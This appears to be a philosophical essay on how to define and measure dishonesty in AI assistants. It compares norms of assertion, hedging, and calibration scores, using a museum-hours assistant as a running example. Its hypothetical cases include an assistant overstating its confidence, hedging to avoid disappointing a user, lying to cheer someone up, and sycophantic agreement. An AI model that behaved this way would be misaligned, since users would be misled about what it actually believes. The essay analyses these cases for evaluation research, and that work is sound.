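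The assistant usually doesn't know which of these users it is talking to. Krauss replies that general knowledge is enough for an estimate. A doctor who has never met a patient still knows roughly how much patients trust doctors, and speakers can expect listeners to resist an outlandish claim. An assistant can make similar guesses from the wording of a question. "Is it open on Monday?" suggests an undecided user, while "It's open on Monday, right?" suggests one who already thinks so. But the test's result depends heavily on these guesses, and a system could pass by wrongly assuming that its users are doubtful.

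This test doesn't require the system to intend to deceive, which is useful if it is unclear whether language models have intentions. According to *A Criterion for Deception*, expected misinformation applies to any system that models the world, models how others see it, and uses those models to choose what to tell them. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that the traditional analysis, which requires intent, excludes much animal deception, such as that of fireflies and butterflies. However, the requirement that the listener be expected to end up worse off does need the system to have expectations about its listener. An assistant that never represents what the user already thinks cannot calculate the expected damage. An evaluator could instead measure real users' credences before and after an answer, but this would show what the assistant should have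 expected rather than what it did expect.

The requirement makes an evaluator's job easier in one respect. Suppose the system's measured credence is 0.55, with a margin of 0.10. A cut-off of 0.5 gives no verdict, because it falls inside the range of 0.45 to 0.65. For an undecided and trusting user, however, the cut-off is 0.7. The whole range lies below that, so the evaluator can conclude that the answer was expected to make the user less accurate. This helps only if the evaluator also has a good estimate of how far the answer will move the user.

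A claim is harder to judge by this standard when many people read it, as when an assistant writes a museum's web page. Krauss accepts that a single statement can be a lie to some of its audience and not to others, and compares it to overturning a raft that carries one person who can swim and one who can't. The person who overturns it can be to blame for harming only the one who can't swim.

That may be right about blame, but the writer of a page has to choose one sentence for all its readers. Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.6. "The museum is open on Mondays" has an expected damage of 0.08 for each undecided and trusting reader in the table and −0.24 for each doubtful one. If 80% of readers are undecided and 20% are doubtful, the average is 0.016, so the sentence does harm overall. If the split is 70% to 30%, the average is −0.016 and the sentence does good, even though the assistant's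 credence and wording are the same.

Averaging also lets gains to some readers offset harm to others, which fits poorly with the raft example. The alternative, protecting the reader with the highest cut-off, would rule out sentences that do very little damage. A reader who moves from 98% to 99% sure has a cut-off of 0.985, so the sentence would fail at a credence of 0.97, although the expected damage is only 0.0003. Ignoring any damage below 0.01 would avoid this problem, but the limit would be as arbitrary as the $100 in Krauss's definition of theft.

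## Judging a claim by the rules of assertion

Someone who learns that the assistant said "Yes, it is open" at a credence of 0.55 might object that it was in no position to say so. Many philosophers hold that a speaker must be in a certain position to assert a claim, a rule Benton calls the epistemic norm of assertion in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*. Proposed requirements include knowing the claim, believing it, and having adequate evidence for it. The norm concerns only the speaker's relation to the claim, so whether a remark is cruel or tactful does not determine whether it satisfies the norm.

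### Four rules and two test cases

Two examples from *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) show clearly how the proposals differ. Miriam has one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, and Lucy tells her, in effect, "Your ticket will lose." Lucy's credence that the ticket will lose is 0.9995. John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks it 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian."

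Timothy Williamson defends the best-known rule, which is to assert a claim only if you know it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the rule forbids every false assertion, however good the evidence for it. It plainly forbids Liam's answer. On the usual view it also forbids Lucy's, because her only evidence is the odds, and the same odds apply to the ticket that will win.

Jason Stanley's rule requires certainty. If certainty meant a credence of exactly 1, the rule would forbid both claims and nearly everything an assistant says. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet (2020) defends a similar view against the objection that such a rule is too strict for ordinary talk. On this view, the standard for certainty varies with context, though the standard for knowledge doesn't. A shop worker might then be certain enough to tell a customer which aisle the squash is in, but not certain enough to swear to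 it in court.

Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey propose rules less demanding than the knowledge rule. Turri's *You gotta believe* cites Douven for a popular objection to the knowledge rule, that it forbids assertions that seem perfectly proper. If a speaker needs only good grounds for belief, the assistant that was 97% sure the museum was open, and hadn't heard about the burst pipe, asserted properly. It broke the knowledge rule, though nobody would blame it. Benton notes that Lackey's rule doesn't require the speaker to believe the claim. Lackey's best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because the evidence supports it. An assistant that passes on a well-supported report despite having a credence of only 0.3 in it could similarly satisfy Lackey's rule and still be insincere.

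Mandelkern and Dorst require the least confidence for an assertion. Their rule is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question at hand, and they think belief doesn't require much confidence. If Liam's confidence is 0.55, he can truthfully say "I think he'll bring Indian," so he may also say "He'll bring Indian."

| Assert a claim only if you | "Your ticket will lose" (0.9995) | "He'll bring Indian" (0.55) |
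|---|---|---|
| know it | forbidden | forbidden |
| are certain of it | forbidden, unless the context lowers the standard | forbidden |
| justifiably believe it | depends on whether odds alone can justify belief | forbidden, if belief needs high confidence |
| believe it in the weak sense | permitted | permitted |

### Why no single credence will do

In the table, knowledge can't be treated as a probability cut-off near the top of the scale, nor weak belief as one near the middle.

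Suppose the museum's own notices about opening hours are wrong once in a thousand times. Someone who has read the notice would have a credence of about 0.999 that the museum is open, and most people would say they know it is. Lucy is even more confident that the lottery ticket will lose but, on the usual view, doesn't know it. So no minimum credence can permit the claim about the museum and forbid the one about the ticket. The claims differ in their evidence, since the notice is about this museum and the odds are the same for every ticket. To apply the knowledge rule, an evaluator therefore has to find out where the system's confidence came from. An assistant might be 99.95% sure because it has read the notice or because nearly all museums in the region open on Mondays, and measuring its credence wouldn't show which.

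The weak rule doesn't follow credence either. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives the example of Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. The chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural answer to "Where do you think he'll go?", and "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is much more likely to be true. "Yale or Harvard" is fine at 68%, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is odd at 70%, because it leaves out the second most likely school for no reason. Whether an answer is acceptable also depends on the question. If someone asks, "Will Latif go to Yale or not?", the natural answer is no.

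Mandelkern and Dorst accept some claims even at a credence of 0.25. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 colleagues have one each, they think "It'll be Claire" is a reasonable reply to "Who do you think is going to win?", though they admit that some readers disagree. They also suggest that two people with the same credence can differ in what they may say. Someone who thinks Miriam will lose can say so, but the same claim sounds very odd from someone who has the same credence and is suspending judgement. An evaluator would find it hard to draw this distinction in a language model, because they have at best a reading of its credence and no separate test for whether it is suspending judgement.

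Assertability could come in degrees without those degrees being credences. The philosopher Sam Carter treats some claims as more assertable than others. On a scale like that, "Your ticket will lose" might rank below "The museum is open" even though the claim about the ticket is more likely to be true.

### What a plain sentence conveys

Liam's defenders and critics agree that people talk this way. Critics can say that he is only predicting, and that predictions follow a looser rule. Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, argues that predictions are not counterexamples to the knowledge rule. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that people talk about the past the same way. When voting has finished but nobody knows the result, "Joe won" can be an ordinary answer to "What do you think happened?" They add that calling every weak statement a prediction or a guess saves the strong rule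 only by definition, unless someone can identify the real assertions without appealing to the rule.

The best evidence for a strong rule of assertion comes from sentences that sound absurd. "Your ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will" is jarring, while "I think your ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will" is fine. If the rule is that speakers must know what they assert, the first speaker admits to breaking it. "How do you know?" is also usually a natural reply to an assertion, which seems to support the same rule.

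Mandelkern and Dorst answer with the example of a game show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host insists on an answer, she says, "The war started in 1760." Nobody would think this improper (though the war began in 1756), and it would be silly to ask how she knows. Yet "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds wrong. The knowledge rule can't explain why, because her plain answer broke the rule too without sounding wrong.

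Explaining the absurdity by a rule of assertion also makes the rule too strict. "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not absolutely certain" and "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" both sound wrong. To explain them in the same way, the rule would have to require speakers to be absolutely certain, or willing to bet their lives, before making an ordinary claim about John's dinner. A defender of the certainty rule might say that mentioning certainty raises the standard for being certain. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the standard would then rise only halfway through the sentence, so the sentence should sound fine.

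They suggest that speakers must act as if absolutely certain while asserting something, but needn't be certain and can say so immediately afterwards. The contestant can give her date and then add, in a separate sentence, that she is only guessing. They call this norm "deeply puzzling" and admit that, so far, it only describes the pattern.

If they are right, a listener who understands the convention won't assume that a speaker who sounds certain is certain. They argue that people do respond this way. Someone who has just heard Liam say that John will bring Indian can report, "Liam thinks John will bring Indian," but not, on that basis alone, "Liam is certain John will bring Indian."

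van Elswyk, in *Representing knowledge*, holds instead that a plain declarative sentence represents the speaker as knowing what it says, because it contains a silent "I know". Benton reaches a similar conclusion without the silent words. If people grasp that assertion requires knowledge, then anyone who asserts something represents themselves as meeting that requirement. This is a claim about what listeners can infer, and it could be true even if speakers are sometimes allowed to assert what they don't know.

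The evidence from reports is inconclusive, because "Liam thinks so" is also true of someone who knows, and a careful reporter might say it in either case. The game show is a harder problem for van Elswyk, as Mandelkern and Dorst point out, because the contestant obviously can't say, "I know that the war started in 1760." A defender could reply that everyone has just heard her deny that she knows, so the signal deceives nobody, and that "My guess is 1760" would have been more natural.

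This dispute matters more for defining dishonesty than the one about what speakers may say, because sincerity depends on what an utterance expresses. The assistant, which assigns the claim a probability of 0.55, is sincere if "Yes, it is open" expresses only a weak belief, but insincere if the answer expresses knowledge. The knowledge reading seems more plausible here, because a user who asks about opening hours hasn't invited a guess and the assistant hasn't said that it is guessing.

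### Trading accuracy for information

Even if the weak rule is too lenient for the museum, it needs an explanation of why people would ever assert something at 0.55. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that speakers balance two aims, being right and being informative. "He'll bring something" is certain to be true and useless. They score an answer by

expected value = P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the answer is true and Q is the share of the possible complete answers that it rules out. J is at least 1 and measures how much the speaker values information. It is roughly the number of times more that a fully informative truth is worth than a truth that rules nothing out. A false answer is worth 0, however specific it is.

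"Indian" rules out three of the four cuisines, so Q is 3/4. The table shows the score of each sensible answer at four values of J, with the best score in bold.

| Answer | P | Q | J = 1 | J = 1.5 | J = 3 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 0.55 | 3/4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.25 | **4.40** |
| Indian or Chinese | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | **1.39** | 3.20 |
| Indian, Chinese or Thai | 0.95 | 1/4 | 0.95 | **1.05** | 1.25 | 1.90 |
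| One of the four | 1 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Indian" overtakes "Indian or Chinese" when 0.55 × J^(3/4) is greater than 0.80 × J^(1/2), that is, when J is above (0.80 ÷ 0.55)⁴, or about 4.5. The best answer also changes when J is about 1.2 and about 2.0. So Liam's answer is best only for someone who values information fairly highly. Lucy hardly needs to value it at all, because on the question of whether Miriam will win, "Your ticket will lose" beats saying nothing once J exceeds 1.001. "It'll be Claire" is the best answer to "Who will win?" only if J is above about 20.

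On a yes-or-no question, the formula produces a cut-off once someone has fixed J. "Yes" and "no" each rule out half the possibilities, and declining to answer scores 1, so "yes" is the best answer when the credence is above both 0.5 and 1 ÷ √J. At a credence of 0.55, the assistant should say "yes" only if J is above 3.3, and at 0.8, only if J is above 1.6. At 0.4 it should never say "yes", because "no" is equally informative and more likely to be true. So on these questions, the weak rule never permits an answer that counts as a lie under the comparative condition.

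The formula is more useful when there are many possible answers, which the comparative condition handled badly. Suppose again that the assistant assigns probability 0.4 to the museum closing at five, 0.3 to six, 0.2 to seven and 0.1 to earlier times. "Five" is the best answer if J is above 9.4. If J is between 2.7 and 9.4, the best answer is "five or six", which is more likely to be true than false and is still informative. The formula also discourages overly precise guesses. If 100 visitor figures are equally likely, J would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰ before naming one of them scored better than naming two, so in practice the assistant should give a range.

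However, Dorst and Mandelkern don't say what J should be. They allow any value from 1 upwards, so all four answers about John's takeaway are permissible. They suggest that people tend to choose a value that makes one answer stand out. For example, if two options have a 40% chance each and two have a 10% chance each, people will tend to name the first two. This is a reasonable account of human guessing, but someone writing rules for an assistant would have to pick a value of J and defend it, much as they would have to with a cut-off.

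The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the 5% chance of Italian is split into 2.5% for pizza and 2.5% for pasta, "Indian" doesn't become the best answer until J reaches 6.5, though nothing about the Indian restaurant has changed. The best answers to separate questions can also conflict, a problem that *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) discusses. The assistant's best single guess about the closing time is five o'clock, but if the user then asks, "So does it close at five?", its best guess is no, with probability 0.6.

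### Which rule people follow, and which works best

In *Evidence and Argument*, Turri argues that observation and experiment show that knowledge is the norm of assertion. In *No Knowledge Required*, Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel report experiments that favour justified belief as the norm and challenge several of Turri's studies.

The two rules disagree about a speaker who has excellent evidence for a false claim, such as the assistant that hadn't heard about the burst pipe. In such cases, participants' answers probably depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Should it have said that the museum was open?" might mean "Was that the best thing to say, given everything that was true?" or "Did it do anything wrong, given what it had to go on?" A participant can consistently say that the assistant shouldn't have said it, in the first sense, and that it did nothing wrong. Only the second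 question bears on honesty. These experiments also concern human speakers, and people may expect something different from a machine.

A developer can choose a rule of assertion for its effects instead of copying the one people already follow. Erik Olsson and Aron Vallinder simulated a network of inquirers who investigate whether a claim is true and tell one another what they think. They looked for how probable an inquirer should consider a claim before asserting it, if the group is to get as close as possible to the truth. Requiring certainty was best when inquiry and communication continued indefinitely, but a lower threshold did better in less idealised cases.

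This fits the simple model of one speaker and one listener, where a moderate cut-off helped the listener more than a very high one. A strict rule makes assertions reliable but delays them, and the delay does little harm only if the group has plenty of time. The museum user has only one short conversation in which to find out about Monday. This lack of time is a reason not to adopt the certainty rule for assistants, though the right cut-off for them can't be determined from the simulation.

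### When breaking the rule is dishonest

A speaker can break any of these rules innocently. Benton distinguishes three ways of acting under a norm. People act reasonably if they believe the norm's condition holds, negligently if they don't consider whether it holds, and viciously if they believe it doesn't. When a judge jails an innocent person, the judge acts reasonably if they believe the person is guilty, negligently if they don't consider whether the person is guilty, and viciously if they believe the person is innocent.

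The same distinction applies to the knowledge rule. The assistant that was 97% sure the museum was open, and thought it knew this, broke the rule reasonably. An assistant that says "Yes, it is open" because helpful answers usually take that form, without considering whether it knows, breaks the rule negligently. One that is 55% sure, recognises that it doesn't know and says "Yes, it is open" anyway breaks it viciously.

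Benton derives a practical rule from this: don't assert a claim if you believe that you don't know it. This is easier to follow than "assert only what you know", since a speaker can't always tell whether it knows something. To test whether an assistant follows the rule, an evaluator could ask it in a neutral conversation, "Do you know whether the museum is open on Monday?", and compare the reply with what it told the user. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but the test relies on self-report, which is often unreliable in language models.

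A vicious assertion in this sense needn't be a lie. Benton's working definition of lying requires the speaker to believe the claim is false and to intend to represent themselves as believing the claim. The assistant at 0.55 doesn't believe the museum is closed.

Also, not every vicious assertion is dishonest. The game-show contestant says that the war started in 1760 while believing that she doesn't know, but she deceives nobody because she has just said that she doesn't know. The museum answer is dishonest because the assistant also hides its lack of knowledge. So a plausible test for dishonesty has two parts: the speaker believes that it lacks the standing the rule requires, and its words lead the listener to think that it has that standing. Van Elswyk's claim matters here because the second part depends on what plain sentences convey.

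Negligence is harder to classify. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' definition counts a careless falsehood as dishonest, although an assistant that never considers whether it knows something seems careless rather than dishonest, since it isn't hiding anything it has noticed. They define an act as dishonest to the extent that it gives the other person objective reason to distrust the agent as a partner in whatever they are doing together. A careless falsehood gives the listener such a reason whether or not the speaker noticed the problem.

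Their standard is useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, but it doesn't separate two faults that need different fixes. A system that misreports what it takes to be true needs different training from one that doesn't check its claims. It seems better to record the two faults separately and call only the first "dishonest".

### Lying as saying what one knows to be false

If knowledge is the norm of assertion, perhaps the definition of lying should mention knowledge too. Ben Holguín, John Turri and Benton have defended versions of the view that a speaker lies only if they know that what they say is false. In *Lying*, Marsili examines the case for this view and thinks it fails.

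The main argument, which Marsili takes from Turri, treats lying as cheating at assertion. Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule, so if the rule is to assert only what you know, a liar knows that they are breaking it. Marsili replies that this shows only that a liar knows that they *don't know* the claim, which is much weaker than knowing that it is false. Someone who believes that the museum is open, but recognises that this is only a hunch, meets the weaker condition. If they say that it is open, they may be irresponsible, but they are saying what they believe. Holguín adds the premise that one lies by asserting the opposite of what one ought to have asserted. Marsili objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion.

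Marsili also gives counterexamples to the knowledge account. Pinocchio owes Lucignolo 15 liras, knows that he has 20 in a hidden pocket of his schoolbag, and says that he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio says the same thing for the same reason but, unknown to him, some of his money has fallen out through a hole in the pocket. If he has lost more than 5 liras, his statement is true, so he can't know that it is false. If he has lost less than 5, his statement is false, but he is right about that only by luck, and philosophers don't usually count lucky true beliefs as knowledge. Either way, on the knowledge account, Pinocchio lied and Bucocchio didn't.

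That seems wrong. The twins had the same beliefs and the same aim, and which one is a liar shouldn't depend on a hole neither knew about. Holguín proposes that someone whose internal state matches a wrongdoer's is open to some criticism too. Marsili replies that "some" is too weak, because the twins seem *equally* to blame.

The lottery also raises a problem for the knowledge account. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.0005 that Miriam's ticket will win, and tells her "Your ticket will win" to cheer her up. This looks like an obvious lie, but the knowledge account implies that it isn't one, because on the usual view nobody knows before the draw that the ticket will lose. The knowledge rule forbids Lucy's claim because of the same feature of knowledge. Holguín can avoid this result, because he thinks knowledge is often weak enough for the assistant to know that the ticket will lose.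 But then the knowledge rule would also permit "Your ticket will lose", and perhaps Liam's answer.

The account also makes it harder to test AI systems for lying. Before calling a claim a lie, an evaluator would have to establish that it was false and that the system's belief about it was well founded, not just lucky. If a system told users the opposite of what it believed, but its belief was mistaken, the account would not count the claim as a lie. Whatever the right norm of assertion is, the test for lying should therefore look at what the system believed, as the belief-based definitions do.

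### What the listener has at stake

The rules so far don't account for what the listener will do with the answer, except by allowing that the context may change the standard. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues make honesty depend on the listener's situation. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and add one they call Consideration. Roughly, a speaker shouldn't state a claim if the speaker has reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake for them, wouldn't rely on it if they knew the speaker's evidence. Norma could therefore tell Bob flatly that it wouldn't rain if he was going on a short walk, but not if he was going on a dangerous hike.

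A little decision theory, which is not part of their account, shows how much the required credence can move. Suppose that acting on a claim gains the listener G if it is true and costs them L if it is false, compared with not acting. Relying on it is worthwhile when the credence is above

L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose three users would each gain 10 from a visit to the museum. From a wasted journey, a neighbour would lose 2, someone on a day trip 30 and someone who would fly in specially 190. The required credences that the museum is open are then 0.17, 0.75 and 0.95. At 0.55 the assistant could say "Yes, it is open" to the neighbour only, at 0.8 to the day tripper as well, and at 0.97 to all three. At 0.4 it couldn't say this even to the neighbour, even though 0.4 exceeds 0.17, because Grice's maxims forbid saying what one believes to be false.

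The maxim also covers evidence about oneself. In another of their examples, Suze cares so much about her friend Jeremy that she notices only the good parts of his music. She sincerely believes it is great, but she knows she is sometimes sycophantic and can't tell when. When Jeremy is deciding whether to show the music to a producer, she isn't fully honest if she just tells him it is great. An assistant with a known tendency to agree with its users is in much the same position, and comparing its credence with its words would not reveal a problem.

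The example is less clear for a system whose beliefs are probabilities. If Suze knows that only six in ten of her enthusiastic verdicts on friends' work are right, she should lower her credence to about 0.6 before she says anything. Her fault is then either failing to correct her credence or stating a verdict without hedging at 0.6, and the other accounts can already describe both. For such a system, Consideration mainly adds the dependence on stakes.

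Mandelkern and Dorst explain high-stakes cases differently. If someone says, "I really need to deposit a check; is the bank open?", and you aren't sure, "I think it's open" is fine but "It's open" is not. In their view, "I think" conveys that you don't know, while the plain sentence leaves open that you do, and someone with an urgent deposit needs to be told which. They don't infer that assertion requires more confidence than belief. On either explanation, the assistant should admit its uncertainty to the user who would fly in. But on theirs, its fault would be leaving out something the user needed, so an evaluator would check for missing information instead of applying a stricter cut-off for confidence.

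An assistant often has little idea what is at stake. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge honesty by what the speaker believes about the listener, even if that belief is mistaken. In their example, a general tells her king that a battle will be won because an oracle said so. She is honest if she believes that he trusts oracles too, even if he has secretly lost faith in them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that wrongly assumes every user lives next door to the museum would be honest, which is too generous unless the assumption was reasonable. They also say the bar is low in most everyday conversations, but an assistant answers the same question for a great many people, and some of them, such as those booking flights, will have more at stake.

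They see a further difficulty in the roles that AI systems play. What honesty requires depends on the purpose of a conversation, which depends partly on each speaker's role. People have a fair idea of what to expect from a friend, a doctor or a tour guide, but nobody has settled which of these a general-purpose assistant resembles. A friend who is 80% sure that a museum is open on Mondays might reasonably say that it is, but the same assertion might be a poor one from the museum's information desk at the same level of confidence. A developer who wants to apply a norm of assertion therefore has to decide what role the assistant is playing before deciding how sure it needs to be.

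## Hedged, numerical and emphatic claims

At a credence of 0.55, the museum assistant could say "It's probably open", "Perhaps it's open" or "I'm 55% sure it's open" instead of answering "Yes, it is open" or staying silent. These wordings avoid some of the problems with bare assertions, but they can also misrepresent the assistant's beliefs, so a definition of dishonesty has to cover them.

### Confidence held and confidence expressed

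Marsili compares the speaker's credence in a claim with the confidence the sentence expresses, and calls the assertion insincere if they differ significantly. If an assistant has a credence of 0.4 that a museum is open and says "Yes, it is open", only the credence is intermediate. If it says "It's probably open" while certain that the museum is closed, only the wording is intermediate. Both are intermediate if it says "It's probably open" with a credence of 0.4.

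Measuring the difference requires assigning a number to each wording. Marsili uses 1 for "certainly", 0.75 for "probably" and 0.5 for "perhaps", but adds that only the order of the numbers matters.

A numerical claim such as "I'm 70% sure the museum is open" gives a specific credence, so it is also a claim about the assistant. If the assistant's credence is 0.95 and it can tell that this isn't 0.7, it is saying something it believes to be false about its own confidence rather than about the museum. If it has misjudged its credence, it is making an honest mistake. The definition also needs some tolerance, since nobody would call "70%" a lie if the credence were 0.72.

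Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion* uses a pair of conversations to show that "probably" can either hedge an answer or be part of what is asserted. If someone asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" is a hedged answer about Jane. If someone asks who *probably* left, the same words make an unhedged claim about a probability. So if an assistant thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a museum is open, but tells a user that it is probably open, the reply is insincere on either reading. If the user asked what the chances are, the assistant has asserted a probability it thinks is wrong. If the user asked whether the museum is open, the assistant has given a hedged answer while thinking the museum is more likely closed.

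Marsili thinks words like "probably" and "certainly" usually work as hedges or reinforcements rather than as reports of the speaker's state of mind. If they were such reports, someone who thinks a claim is 90% likely and says it is "certainly" true would be insincere simply because they aren't certain, which Marsili finds counterintuitive.

Some qualifiers express imprecision rather than uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who was interested in words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy. An assistant that calls a partly open museum "sort of open" may be certain of the facts, so an evaluator shouldn't score the phrase as low confidence.

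### Saying too much and saying too little

Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.75, and an undecided user moves from 0.5 to whatever confidence the wording expresses. The last column gives the damage to the user's accuracy, measured by the Brier score, that the assistant should expect.

| Wording | Expressed | Expressed minus held | Lie on Marsili's test | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
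| "It's certainly open" | 1 | +0.25 | no | 0 |
| "It's probably open" | 0.75 | 0 | no | −0.06 |
| "Perhaps it's open" | 0.5 | −0.25 | no | 0 |

People naturally judge it worse for the assistant to say "certainly" than "perhaps", even though both words miss its credence by the same amount. Marsili therefore calls it naive to think they are equally insincere. Words like these change the speaker's commitment to the truth of the claim as well as the confidence expressed. Someone who says "certainly" takes on more responsibility for being right, so misrepresenting their confidence breaks a stronger commitment. Someone who says "perhaps" seems to be taking care not to say more than they know.

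Krauss's worse-off requirement doesn't reproduce this judgement if damage is measured by the Brier score. The user starts 0.25 below the assistant's credence. "Perhaps" leaves them there and "certainly" moves them to 0.25 above it, so the expected damage is zero in both cases. The logarithmic score does separate the two answers, because its penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite. Neither score captures the fact that "perhaps" gives the user a reason to check the museum's website and "certainly" doesn't.

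The philosopher Gabriel Falkenberg called overstatements "hard lies" and understatements "soft lies". Marsili objects that many of them aren't lies at all. Under the comparative condition, none of the three wordings in the table is a lie, because the assistant thinks the museum is more likely open than closed. For the same reason, "It's definitely open" isn't a lie when the assistant's confidence is 0.8, though it overstates that confidence by 0.2. A rule of assertion that requires certainty would be stricter, since "definitely" expresses a certainty that the assistant lacks. Marsili also points out that an understatement can be a serious lie. If an assistant is certain the museum is closed, saying "It's probably open" is much worse than saying "It's certainly open" with a confidence of 0.75.

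Jung, in *Gradual Lies*, turns the comparison into a definition. On this proposal,

degree of lying = degree of assertion − degree of belief

where "I think" lowers the degree of assertion and "I swear" or "definitely" raises it. If we use Marsili's figures for the degree of assertion, "certainly" at 0.75 is a lie of degree 0.25, "probably" is a lie of degree 0, and "perhaps" comes out at −0.25. The formula therefore captures the asymmetry between overstating and understating, provided that a negative result means no lie.

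The formula has difficulty with small degrees of lying. Jung observes that speakers almost never have a credence of 1. If a plain sentence counts as a full-strength assertion, nearly everything people say is a lie to some small degree, and a definition would still need a cut-off to separate the lies that matter. The formula also gives the same result, 0.4, for a speaker who says "certainly" with a credence of 0.6 and one who says "perhaps" with a credence of 0.1, though only the first believes the claim is more likely true than false. Finally, subtracting a degree of belief from a degree of commitment assumes that the two share a scale.

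Jung argues that the formula improves on Krauss's account because it includes bald-faced lies, which deceive nobody and so leave nobody worse off. Krauss's proviso about trust weakens this objection by letting a lie that everyone sees through meet the requirement. Benton's user who is already certain of the falsehood is a better counterexample to Krauss's account. Jung's formula handles that case because it doesn't mention the listener.

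### When a hedge removes the assertion

A speaker can lie only by asserting something, and a strong enough hedge can turn an assertion into something weaker. For example, Marsili classes "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" as a supposition. "Tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" is a promise, but adding "perhaps" makes it a suggestion. Marsili concludes that someone who says "perhaps" while certain that the claim is false misleads the listener but doesn't lie. Carson also thinks that a speaker lies only if they guarantee the truth of the claim to some minimum degree.

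That minimum depends partly on one's theory of assertion. Benton and van Elswyk explain that a defender of the knowledge rule has good reason to treat "Jane, I guess, left the party" as a different speech act, since someone who openly guesses does nothing wrong by not knowing. But this view may require as many speech acts as there are degrees of confidence. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon instead treats such acts as types of assertion and requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons. But if the same rule governs hedged and plain assertions, it is hard to say what a speaker gains by hedging.

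van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, separate two effects of a phrase like "I think". It commits the speaker only to thinking the claim, and it implies that the speaker doesn't know it. The implication can be cancelled. "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least" leaves open whether the speaker knows, yet still sounds weaker than the plain sentence.

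If a bare assertion such as "It's open" conveyed only a reasonable belief, adding "I reasonably believe" shouldn't weaken it, but it does. Mandelkern and Dorst's view that "I think" signals a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the example with "at least", where that signal is absent but the claim is still weaker. This is evidence that "Yes, it is open" expresses more than a belief held with 0.55 confidence.

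Exactly when a hedged claim stops being an assertion matters less for judging an AI system's honesty than for a theory of lying. An assistant that says "It's probably open" at a credence of 0.1 overstates its confidence by 0.65 and gives the user a bad reason to go. The statement is misleading and dishonest whether or not it counts as a lie.

### Hedging to avoid an unwelcome answer

Suppose a user has already bought a train ticket and asks whether the museum will be open. The assistant is 0.97 confident that it will be closed but, to avoid disappointing the user, says, "Perhaps it's closed that day." "Perhaps" expresses a confidence of 0.5, so the assistant understates its confidence by 0.47, nearly twice the gap in the "certainly" example.

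None of the tests for lying handles this well. Under Marsili's account, "perhaps" makes the remark a supposition, and Jung's formula gives a negative number. Whether the worse-off requirement is met depends on what the user thought beforehand. An undecided user who stays at 0.5 suffers no damage. If a user had read a notice and was 0.8 confident that the museum was closed, but falls to 0.5 on hearing "perhaps", the expected damage is 0.47² − 0.17² = 0.19. So the requirement detects the fault when the assistant undermines a correct suspicion, but not when it fails to inform an undecided user.

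The remark is dishonest because it implies that the assistant doesn't know. Benton and van Elswyk note that it is strange to say, "Maybe Jane left the party, and I know this." A listener who hears only "maybe" reasonably infers that the speaker can't make a firmer claim. The assistant's remark is true but misleading, since it is possible that the museum is closed. A definition of dishonesty that covers only overstatement would permit it.

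Caution can produce the same words, so a single answer may not show the motive. A pattern across answers would be more revealing, such as an assistant with equal confidence saying "It's open" when the answer was welcome and "Perhaps it's closed" when it wasn't. There is some indirect evidence that models respond to tone in this way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or a user sounded anxious. This doesn't show that the models held back a confident answer, because they may not have had one.

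### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set out a widely used way to score faithful calibration, the match between a system's words and its own credence. They estimate the model's confidence in a claim from repeated answers, as the share that don't contradict it. They define the claim's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone, and in practice another language model estimates this. The faithfulness of a response is then

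1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over all the claims in it.

Suppose the assistant says, "The museum is open on Monday, and it may close at five." Out of 20 repeated answers, 11 agree that it is open and 8 are compatible with it closing at five, so the confidences are 0.55 and 0.40. If a reader would give the plain claim 0.95 and the hedged one 0.50, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.10. The mean gap is 0.25, so the response scores 0.75. The score ignores the direction of each gap, so overstating and understating count as equally bad, a view Marsili rejects. An evaluator who wants to distinguish them has to keep the sign of each gap.

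A model that is nearly always confident can get a high score by always sounding confident. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues group claims by the model's confidence, average the faithfulness in each group, and average the groups. They say that a score of 0.5 on this measure corresponds to a model whose decisiveness doesn't depend on its confidence, and that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

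The figure of 0.5 is right for a system that always sounds certain. If its confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence averages 0.5. But a system that said "perhaps" about everything, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would have an average gap of only 0.25 and would score 0.75. This is better than the leading models, even though, as Yona and colleagues warn, uniform hedging carries no information about any particular answer. An evaluator should therefore also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

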